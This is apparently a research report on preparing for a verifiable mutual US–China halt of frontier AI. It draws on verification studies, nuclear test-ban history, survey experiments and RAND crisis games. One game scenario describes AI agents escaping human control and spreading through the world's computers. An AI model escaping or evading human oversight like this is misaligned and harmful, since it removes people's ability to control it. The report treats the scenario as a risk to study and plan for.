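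Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. This guess assumes that individuals and companies tend to obey the law, so it is weak evidence about a project ordered by the Chinese state. If AI systems eventually do the research, such a project would also need fewer people who might reveal it. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

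### What is ready

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded 35 measures by technological readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They rated 15 as high, meaning they faced no technical hurdles, and 12 as medium, meaning they needed significant work. They rated the other eight as low because they had no working prototype.

A high grade means a government could introduce the measure, but a determined state might still defeat it. For example, Barnett and colleagues gave a high grade to monitoring at data centres, which includes using outside measurements to work out what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when the operator is a state trying to deceive inspectors.

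| What to check | Could start now or soon | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Sales records, satellite images, inspections, cameras | Chips that report their own location |
| Use of data centres | Confirmed shutdown, resident inspectors, limits on connections | Cable taps, secure sites for rerunning work, security features in chips |
| Research | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Reliable automated checks of code and of models' work |

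Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research before they can be used. One of the more promising is a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips to monitor them. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for use in less than two years, though the pace will depend partly on funding. Until then, physical access can often make up for missing technology.

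Aaron Scher of MIRI, which wants a halt, helped write the survey, the list of requirements, the draft treaty and the study of research bans. MIRI's researchers therefore have an interest in showing that verification is possible, but they agree with the RAND-led study that the main technical methods are not ready for use against a determined state.

### What inspectors might learn

Relying on physical access creates a problem for counter-intelligence officials. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models, or help someone steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Inspectors might also discover military work on the same computers, and a monitoring device could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between deterring cheating and protecting secrets.

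American data centres are vulnerable even without foreign inspectors. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an attack that stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. Another attack could have disabled a similar site for months. The report behind the story, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warned that Chinese "trojan horses" could get deep inside American data centres through existing supply chains. Inspections would therefore add less danger than they would at secure sites, but few officials would see that as a reason to admit Chinese inspectors.

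Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries examine every monitoring device before anyone installs it. They also propose small computing centres that both countries would guard. These would rerun samples of an operator's work and report whether the operator's declaration was true, without showing the model to either side's inspectors. Nobody has built such a centre for this purpose. Sensitive code and data would have to pass through it, so a security flaw could expose them. Both countries would also have to trust the chips inside, whoever made them.

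Under the draft treaty, sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. But a government that wanted to hide a banned project might well choose a military site.

The draft also lets the treaty's council use remote switches to disable chips whose use it cannot verify. American officials could see these switches as a way for China, or a hacker, to shut down American computers. Requiring both governments to approve each shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would also let China block the shutdown of its own chips.

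A complete shutdown is the easiest halt to verify with today's methods. It also exposes the fewest secrets, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off without seeing any code or weights. Its drawback is that both countries would lose the economic value of the AI services that run on those chips.

### How much of the lead a cheater could take

No set of checks would catch every breach immediately. An official therefore needs to know how far China could get before the United States was racing again. Suppose that the United States stands still until it resumes, while China advances at full pace, meaning as fast as it would have without a halt. Then, in months:

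remaining lead = original lead − (time to detect + time to resume)

If the United States starts with a seven-month lead, and detecting a violation takes two months and resuming takes one, it still leads by four months. If detection takes five months and resuming takes three, it ends up a month behind. Detection time has to include any months Washington spends deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

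It may be too pessimistic to assume that a secret project would move at full pace. A hidden 10-megawatt site would draw about 1% of the power of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre, so the project might move slowly. At half pace, the eight-month delay would shrink the lead by four months, to three. But the lead could also shrink by more than the length of the delay, for example if China stole an American model or if its own AI sped up its research.

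China could instead violate the halt openly by expelling inspectors and restarting its largest data centres. The United States would know within days, and its loss would depend almost entirely on how quickly it could resume its own AI development.

That speed depends on whether the United States had kept its data centres and research teams. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. If detection took two months and the United States then had to build for four, one month of its lead would remain. If it had to build for 12, it would be seven months behind. American companies would therefore need to keep their data centres intact and their research teams together during a halt.

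China would keep its data centres too, and could restart just as quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips and ending their production, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to keep the chips and monitor them, so that people could keep using existing AI.

### Leaving the agreement

A withdrawal clause can add to the delay. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. If the United States took two months to detect a breach, gave notice and then needed one month to restart, China would have advanced for 15 months and would be eight months ahead. The draft also requires a country that withdraws to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so the United States would have little left to restart.

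The draft responds to cheating by trying to stop the cheater, first through pressure such as sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military strikes. It does not give the other country a right to resume development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An official who would accept a halt only if America could restart would have good reason to reject this draft.

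Finke proposes a shorter commitment, with a five-year term and a possible two-year extension. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is meant to let them leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have joined, that they cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and that construction will not become faster.

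A four-month notice period would still be too long if China itself were cheating. Two months to detect the breach, four months' notice and one month to restart would use up the whole seven-month lead. To keep any of that lead, the United States would need the right to suspend its obligations as soon as it confirmed a breach.

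## Historical cases: how nuclear test bans won or lost security officials

American officials have had to decide before whether to stop a weapons programme if a rival did the same. Between 1958 and 1999 they weighed an informal pause in nuclear testing and several treaties to limit or end it. A test ban slowed the development of new weapons, because nobody could be sure a new design worked without exploding one, but it left existing weapons in place. The officials' memos, testimony and votes are the closest record of how security officials judge a reciprocal halt.

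### A moratorium without inspectors

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and fear of radioactive fallout put all three under pressure to stop. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

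The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent treaty opened on 31 October 1958. Nobody had built the monitoring posts, so during the moratorium each side had to rely on the other's word.

Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how a test ban would affect the American lead in nuclear weapons. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought a ban would leave the United States ahead in most kinds of warhead. Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, believed American superiority depended on further tests. By late 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing everywhere except in the atmosphere. According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs, they argued that without verification the testing moratorium was in effect a one-sided halt, and that time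 was "working to our disadvantage".

In August 1961 the Joint Chiefs saw a "strong possibility" that the Soviets were testing in secret, but they had no proof, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found no evidence of any tests. A panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky would not say whether the Soviets were cheating, but thought the United States could wait to test. It reasoned that if only the Soviets tested, they might pull ahead in some areas within three or four years, but would need so many tests to do so that they would be more likely to get caught.

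The Chiefs were ready to deceive the Soviets too. That spring they had recommended resuming tests without announcing it and, if anyone noticed, passing them off as research on detecting earthquakes. The deputy defence secretary doubted that an open society could keep up the pretence.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. American monitors detected at least 45 explosions over the next two months. A secret American assessment of 7 September, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), concluded that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites for many months and had probably decided in late July to resume testing. Soviet commanders wanted the tests, especially for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong in the crisis over West Berlin. Earlier in the year, the Soviets had probably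 expected the Americans to resume first.

The Soviets prepared this breakout in secret and then carried it out openly. The monitoring posts discussed in Geneva would have given no warning, because they were meant to detect explosions.

Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower in January, ordered underground tests within days. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. Kennedy caused some of the delay by insisting on reviewing every proposed test. But the United States was also unprepared. In 1958 the Chiefs had urged the government to keep its testing task force together, but it had broken up the task force anyway. The company that made cables for the test sites had stopped production and needed months to restart.

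Some people suggested another moratorium, during which the United States would stay ready to resume testing. Kennedy rejected the idea in a televised address in March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on alert until another nation broke its word. His administration had studied standby readiness and found it "impossible of execution".

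In 1963, President Kennedy paused some tests during negotiations but again ruled out an indefinite moratorium (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). In March 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still advising against any unverified or unilateral moratorium (*Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing*, 1980).

The breach did less harm than these reactions suggest. Experts from the two main American weapons laboratories later found that an early review had greatly overestimated what the Soviets gained from their 1961 tests. The two countries had gone almost three years without an open test, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, calls the moratorium a partial success that later failed. But officials mainly remembered that the Soviets had used it to prepare for new tests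 while the United States had not.

### How the Joint Chiefs came to accept the 1963 treaty

Negotiators spent the next two years arguing about inspections. A small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on instruments, so the United States wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for 20 visits a year and eventually came down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

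US Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, which made a test ban look harder to police than it was and so made agreement harder. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed avoiding the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, while letting underground tests continue. Each country could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so neither would need inspections.

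The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (16 July 1963), they called the proposal "militarily disadvantageous" and wrote that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. They thought the Soviets could get away with some secret tests. They also doubted that Washington would act on a violation, because American experts would first have to agree that one had occurred, the evidence would have to convince the rest of the world, and friendly countries would press the United States to overlook it.

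Kennedy tried to keep these views quiet until he had a treaty. On 9 July he told the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, that a formal finding against a ban might leak while the American negotiator was in Moscow. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said on a tape that the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2007) released. On 21 July the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a paper on the arguments for and against the treaty. The CIA's director, John McCone, replied that it was too late to ask whether the ban was in America's interest, according to his *Memorandum for the Record* (Office of the Historian, 1963). McNamara then dropped the idea.

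Kennedy met the Chiefs on 24 July, a day before the negotiators finished. He promised not to reduce military readiness and asked them to judge the treaty on "the broadest considerations, not just military factors". The Chiefs then questioned intelligence officials and weapons scientists. Three scientists said the Soviets could make no major advance in secret without a substantial risk of detection. Two others thought the Soviets might find that risk worth taking, because small tests might reveal weaknesses in American weapons.

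On 12 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty. Poole could hardly think of another time they had reversed themselves so abruptly. The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives their reasoning and sets four conditions. The Soviets must have no important technical advantage that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming. Successful cheating must not seriously affect the balance of military power. The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay. A treaty that does not fully meet the first two conditions must bring enough other benefits to compensate.

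The Chiefs found that the treaty had military disadvantages, but that the United States could accept them with four safeguards:

- a large and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviets broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

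The third safeguard was meant to prevent a repeat of 1961, when the United States had no task force and no cables. Kennedy had called something close to it impossible 17 months earlier. Underground testing made it more practical, because the scientists would have real experiments to run while they waited. The Chiefs had already noted in their July memo that such tests could keep the laboratories active and retain key staff.

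The safeguards cannot fully explain why the Chiefs changed their minds. The July memo also recommended underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric tests, yet it opposed the ban. Between July and August, the Chiefs grew less worried about cheating and gave more weight to politics. They hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, testified that the treaty was "a net disadvantage" on military and technical grounds alone, but that he approved it for political reasons. He and his colleagues denied that Kennedy had pressured them, though they knew how much he wanted their support.

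Some officers never accepted the treaty. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, told senators that it was "not in the best interests of the U.S.", Time reported.

Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing that he would carry out the safeguards. His letter was instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. On 24 September the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19.

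Underground tests then became routine, and in 1971 a Pentagon official credited them with much of the effectiveness of America's newest missiles. Readiness to test in the atmosphere declined because it was expensive, atmospheric tests would have been unpopular, and underground tests had made them less necessary. In January 1976 President Ford reduced the promise of prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on that capability.

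Poole later wrote that none of the dire consequences the Chiefs had predicted came about. The benefits were also smaller than the treaty's supporters had hoped. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and both China and France continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

### Measuring each other's tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, mainly because it disagreed with the Soviet Union about how to measure an explosion's size, or yield. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. This would require American technicians to work at the Soviet test site.

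In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods on real explosions. For the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The White House said it hoped the test would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The second took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. That day the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

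Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the Americans mattered more than the measuring techniques. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, who also took part, said both sides came to trust each other by working step by step. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes both men.

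Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new rules for verifying the treaty on 1 June 1990. The Senate Intelligence Committee found the monitoring sufficient, although the Soviets could slightly exceed the 150-kiloton limit without the United States being certain of it. Exceeding it by much would require a "lengthy, costly and risky covert evasion effort". The committee could accept imperfect verification because the violations that monitoring might miss would be small.

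The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none on 25 September 1990, with an updated set of safeguards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiments' success with leading to ratification that December. The experiments settled the technical dispute that had been holding up the treaty, but the easing of the Cold War had made them possible and would have helped the treaty anyway. The treaty was also modest, since both countries could go on testing.

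David Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification of this treaty and two others, concluded that presenting technical issues early makes them much less politicised at the end. His conclusion rests on his own experience, but it supports the case for developing ways to check a halt before anyone has to vote on one.

The experiment is the nearest precedent for that approach. It took nine months from the summit agreement to the second explosion, and neither government had to accept the treaty's checks first. The United States and China could each do an AI training run of a declared size while experts from both countries tried to measure it. This would show whether proposed monitoring devices work, and what secrets they expose, without committing either country to a halt. In the nuclear case, though, the two superpowers had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit 14 years before they tested how to measure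 it.

### Why the same method failed in 1999

The United States had already stopped testing when the Senate considered a complete ban in 1999. Congress had imposed a nine-month moratorium in October 1992, and the country was still observing one. In August 1995 President Clinton announced his support for a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit every nuclear explosion, however small. Like the Joint Chiefs in 1963, he made his support conditional on safeguards.

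Clinton's support for the test ban treaty came with six safeguards. The first was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, through which scientists would keep existing weapons reliable using supercomputers, giant lasers and X-rays of mock warheads. Congress gave it $68.9 billion between 1996 and 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. The next four covered the laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, better monitoring and better intelligence. Under the last, senior officials would report each year whether the weapons were still safe and reliable. If the president decided that only a test could show whether they were, the United States would withdraw from the treaty.

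This package won over the Joint Chiefs. Their chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that they supported ratification "with the safeguards package". Senators added the safeguards to the resolution without objection. Jesse Helms, a leader of the treaty's opponents, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate still rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 needed for ratification.

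Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that only testing could prove American weapons would work. They also thought a strong American arsenal discouraged allies from building their own nuclear weapons. Six former defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger and Dick Cheney, wrote to the Senate's leaders that confidence in the weapons would decline without tests. They disagreed with the officers then in charge of the armed forces.

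| Treaty and Senate vote | Tests still allowed | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963: 80–19 | All underground tests | Detection from outside the country |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1990: 98–0 | Underground tests up to 150 kilotons | Seismic monitoring and measurements at test sites |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999: 48–51 | None | International monitoring network and inspections |

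The two treaties that passed let the laboratories keep testing. In 1963 the first safeguard was to continue the testing that weapons scientists were already doing. In 1999 it was a substitute for testing that was only six years old, and nobody could yet know whether it would keep warheads reliable for decades. The complete ban also brought back the problem of detecting small underground explosions, which negotiators had avoided in 1963.

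Politics had also changed. Kennedy bargained with the leader of the opposing party and gained his support. In 1999 only four Republicans voted for the treaty and no Democrat voted against it, and the Congressional Research Service found that arguments rarely if ever persuaded either side. Some senators may therefore have voted the same way regardless of the safeguards.

In 1990 the Senate called for continued underground testing as a safeguard, but Congress stopped the tests two years later. Opponents of the complete ban have since argued that the United States did not carry out its past safeguards properly and would do no better with new ones. An official considering an AI halt could likewise doubt that Congress would keep paying for the ability to restart.

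The United States did not resume testing after rejecting the treaty. A moratorium that Congress had set at nine months was still in force ten years after the vote. Supporters of a halt can take this as evidence that security officials will accept a pause they are free to end. But it also fits the fear that a temporary pause becomes permanent because no president wants to be the one to end it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

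The Chiefs' safeguards mostly protected the ability to keep testing, whereas halt readiness prepares a country to stop. Only one of the four safeguards, better detection, is also part of halt readiness as its advocates usually describe it. A halt-readiness package modelled on the 1963 safeguards would add a funded plan for restarting AI development and a quick way to leave the agreement.

An AI halt would need a shorter withdrawal period than the 1963 test ban treaty, which required 90 days' notice. The Joint Chiefs found that notice period satisfactory, and it carried little risk if the Panofsky panel was right that even secret testing would take three or four years to give the Soviets an edge. Waiting 90 days would be much riskier with an AI lead measured in months.

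Kennedy's doubts about standby readiness also apply to AI. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, which kept weapons scientists at work. A strict halt would not let AI researchers keep building more capable models. They could work on safety or on products that use existing models, and companies could run those models on the same chips, so less might decay than in the testing programme after 1958. But people who know how to manage the largest training runs might get out of practice or leave. Pacing is closer to the 1963 treaty than a full halt is, because it would let some development continue.

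Another difference is that the government ran the nuclear tests and paid for the laboratories, so a president could order testing to stop or restart. Private companies own the largest AI data centres and employ the researchers. During a long halt they might sell chips, cut staff or move into other work, and the government would have to pay or compel them to stay ready. A halt could also reduce AI companies' revenue, which gives them a reason to oppose it. The weapons laboratories had no such reason, because nuclear tests had no customers.

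A secret AI training run would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. American monitors picked up the Soviet tests of September 1961 as they happened, and Kennedy responded within days. The first sign of a secret training run might be a new model in use. In this respect AI is more like small underground tests, which were hard to detect and prevented a complete ban in 1963, so the negotiators banned only what each side could detect. An AI agreement could likewise cover only large data centres, though hidden sites would matter more as training became more efficient.

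The Chiefs' second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. They could dismiss Soviet cheating as "a relatively minor factor" because the United States had a large arsenal that a few secret tests could not offset. McNamara had even favoured a complete ban because he thought it would lock in America's technical lead. An official can make the same case for an AI halt if a secret project would gain only a few months. But no safeguard that depends on catching up afterwards would satisfy an official who expects superintelligence to settle the contest for good.

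Such an official could still accept a halt under the Chiefs' fourth condition if its other benefits were large enough. In 1963, the benefits the Chiefs counted on were a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing and fewer nuclear powers. With AI, the main benefit would be a lower risk of losing control of the technology, which would only persuade an official who believes in that risk.

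## Experiments and crisis simulations: does reciprocity or the messenger change minds?

The records of 1963 cannot show which of several influences did most to change the Joint Chiefs' minds about the test ban. An experiment can separate such influences by giving similar groups of people the same proposal but changing one detail, such as who makes it. Political scientists and psychologists have run such experiments on peace proposals, mostly with ordinary citizens. RAND has run simulated AI crises with officials.

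### The same gesture from a hawk and a dove

Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed 1,200 Americans in the spring of 2017 about a hypothetical US president, in a scenario set in 2027 in which relations with China were tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. The survey randomly varied the president's party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled Arctic exercises, and half that he had left policy unchanged.

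The withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of reputation and policy had about 300 people, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 points. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. According to the journal version, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), the hawk had this advantage because people had more confidence in a friendly gesture when a hawk made it, and because they saw a hawk who made one as a moderate.

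The researchers then told people how China had responded. Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020) reports that both presidents lost support when China took advantage of the withdrawal, but the dove lost much more than the hawk. When China responded in kind, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still worse off.

This president moved first and alone, so his gesture resembles a unilateral pause more than a mutual halt. China reciprocated only afterwards, and people still judged the dovish president poorly. They might have judged him more favorably if he had promised to withdraw only once China did, but the experiment did not include that offer.

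The foreign leader's reputation matters too. In a November 2019 follow-up with 1,455 people, Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust his country to keep the bargain. An American hawk could therefore make a halt easier to sell at home without increasing trust in Beijing.

### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why the messenger might matter to well-informed politicians. They did not run an experiment. They built a model of how the Senate approves arms control treaties and compared it with the history of four of them. In the model, a politician judges military spending by

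U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the share its rival spends. The first part is what the United States has left for everything else. The second part is America's share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by γ, which is higher for hawks.

Suppose the rival spends 4% and the United States spends 5%. A dove with γ = 0.16 would want the United States to spend 4%, and a hawk with γ = 0.25 would want it to spend 6%. The dove would gladly sign a treaty cutting American spending to 4% even if he knew the rival would cheat, so senators can't learn from his signature whether the treaty is safe.

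A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject, usually by agreeing to more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The senator's endorsement influences colleagues even when everyone knows about the deal, because the senator would demand more to back an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and colleagues can see how much the president conceded.

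George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, and no senator voted against it. Barack Obama's New START set a similar limit of 1,550. Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise America's nuclear weapons, but the treaty still passed by only 71 votes to 26, with the support of about a third of Republicans. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate hard enough. New START's stronger verification did not make approval easier, since its new inspection rules gave senators more to question, whereas Bush had relied on an older treaty's inspections.

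The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the president's reputation, because Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and by 2010 Republicans had stronger partisan reasons to deny Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and real hawkishness look the same in their model. They also regard the Joint Chiefs' support as necessary but not always sufficient, which fits the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

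Many advocates of halt readiness are in the dove's position. MIRI would accept a short American pause in some circumstances, so officials can infer little from its support for a mutual agreement about whether China would comply. A general or senator who normally opposed limits on AI would be more convincing, but might want more money for military AI or for the ability to restart in return.

An AI halt could also be harder to pass than an arms treaty. Few interest groups lobby over arms control, so a president can focus on a few senators. On trade, companies lobby Congress and supply it with information, so a president has more people to satisfy. AI companies could lobby over a halt in the same way.

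### Proposals credited to the adversary

People also tend to rate a proposal lower because it comes from the other side, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Maoz, Ward and colleagues tested this in three studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict (*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, 2002). In one, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli government peace plan lower when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

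The effect also appeared when a proposal came from people's own side. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought a proposal credited to Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for their adversaries. A hawkish American official might likewise think a mutual halt favors China, even if an American safety group proposed it. The third study examined whether people also interpret a plan's terms differently depending on its author. If they do, "mutual" and "verified" might mean less to an official when Beijing uses the words.

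Marking a proposal down in this way is sometimes justified. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that someone unsure of a proposal's value can reasonably learn from who supports it. If Beijing welcomed a halt, an American official might suspect that China had found a way to cheat or expected to lose less than the United States. Mutual standby capacity cannot avoid that suspicion, because it requires China's agreement.

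These studies concern a territorial conflict in which both peoples had lived with violence for decades, so the effect could be weaker for a technical agreement about data centres. It could also be stronger among security officials than among the public. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) note that earlier research links reactive devaluation to hawkish foreign policy choices.

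### Do officials react as citizens do?

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after he corrected for the number of comparisons. This suggests the hawk's advantage would probably hold among officials too.

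Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but doubted how much it proves, because most of the experiments affected neither citizens nor elites. If a change in wording affects neither group, the two will look alike whatever the differences between them. Only 28 of the changes had a significant effect on the public, and citizens and elites differed in 12 of those (43%). Of the 30 that had a significant effect on elites, the groups differed in 19.

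| Experiments compared | Share in which elites and public differed |
|---|---|
| All 162 of Kertzer's comparisons | 12% |
| The 28 that moved the public | 43% |
| The 30 that moved elites | 63% |

The last two figures probably exaggerate the gap, because choosing experiments with large effects in one group also selects those in which chance inflated that group's result. Guntermann and Lenz warn that they have too few cases for firm conclusions. But the hawk's advantage did move the public, so the 43% is a better guide to that advantage than the 12%.

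The evidence that elites resemble the public is stronger for opinions. Kertzer compared surveys of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 citizens from 1975 to 2018. After he adjusted for differences such as age and education, the correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. But foreign policy leaders are a broad group, and an officer who tracks China's AI programme has secret information and professional responsibilities that the public and most of those leaders lack.

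### AI crises played by officials

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the president's senior security advisers. Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

One scenario, Two Moonshots, begins with the security officials' objection already confirmed. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs.

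Players often proposed speeding up American companies by investing, relaxing energy rules and opening up secret government data. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The recommendations in the summary do not include a halt.

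As in the strategic models, how much players would give up for an agreement depended on how seriously they took the danger. But the scenario did not give them a working system for checking China's compliance, so their choices are little evidence of how they would have used one.

They wanted information most. They could not judge whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the American company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. They also wanted it to be able to assess whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. A government would need some of the same abilities to decide when to trigger a halt.

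In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack strikes the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in four runs favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A warning meant to trigger a mutual halt could instead start a confrontation if Washington mistook an accident for a Chinese attack.

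These players found that the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack. They wanted a way to identify, track and shut down infected systems, backup systems for essential services, and faster analysis of AI models. Shutting down infected machines is different from stopping the training of new models, but both need some of the same tools. This supports Barnett and Scher's claim that halt readiness also serves ordinary security aims.

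The exercises are better at revealing such gaps than at predicting decisions. Smith and colleagues use them to explore poorly understood problems, and Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The players risk nothing, and the scenario's writers decide what China does. RAND did not randomly assign players to different versions of a crisis, so it cannot show what caused their choices.

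### The missing experiment

None of these studies or exercises asked security officials to judge readiness for a mutual halt alongside a unilateral pause. A test of the central claim about halt readiness would do so directly. Researchers could give current and former officials the same briefing, with a seven-month American lead and a warning that AI might soon escape control, and then assign each of them at random to one of three proposals:

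- the United States stops for six months, whatever China does
- the United States and China both stop now, with inspections
- the two countries build the means to stop and check each other now, and decide later whether to use them.

Comparing support for the first two proposals would show how much reciprocity matters, and comparing the second and third would show whether officials prefer the capacity to halt over a commitment to do so. The researchers could also vary the messenger by crediting each proposal to an AI safety group, a hawkish retired general or the Chinese government.

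Officials would then estimate the chance that China would stop, and the chance that having the tools would lead the United States to halt alone, which bears on the most damaging objection to halt readiness. They would see all three proposals together and rank them only after answering, so that the contrast could not affect their first judgement. Anonymous answers would help, because an official might not want to look soft on China in front of colleagues.

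With about 100 officials per proposal, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. The same 300 people would be enough to compare the three messengers, but not to tell whether the messenger matters more for one proposal than for another. Recruiting them would be hard but possible. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, ran an experiment with the staff of American foreign policy think tanks. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. RAND's 1,400 hours of play equal about 700 places in two-hour sessions, though some people may have played more than once.

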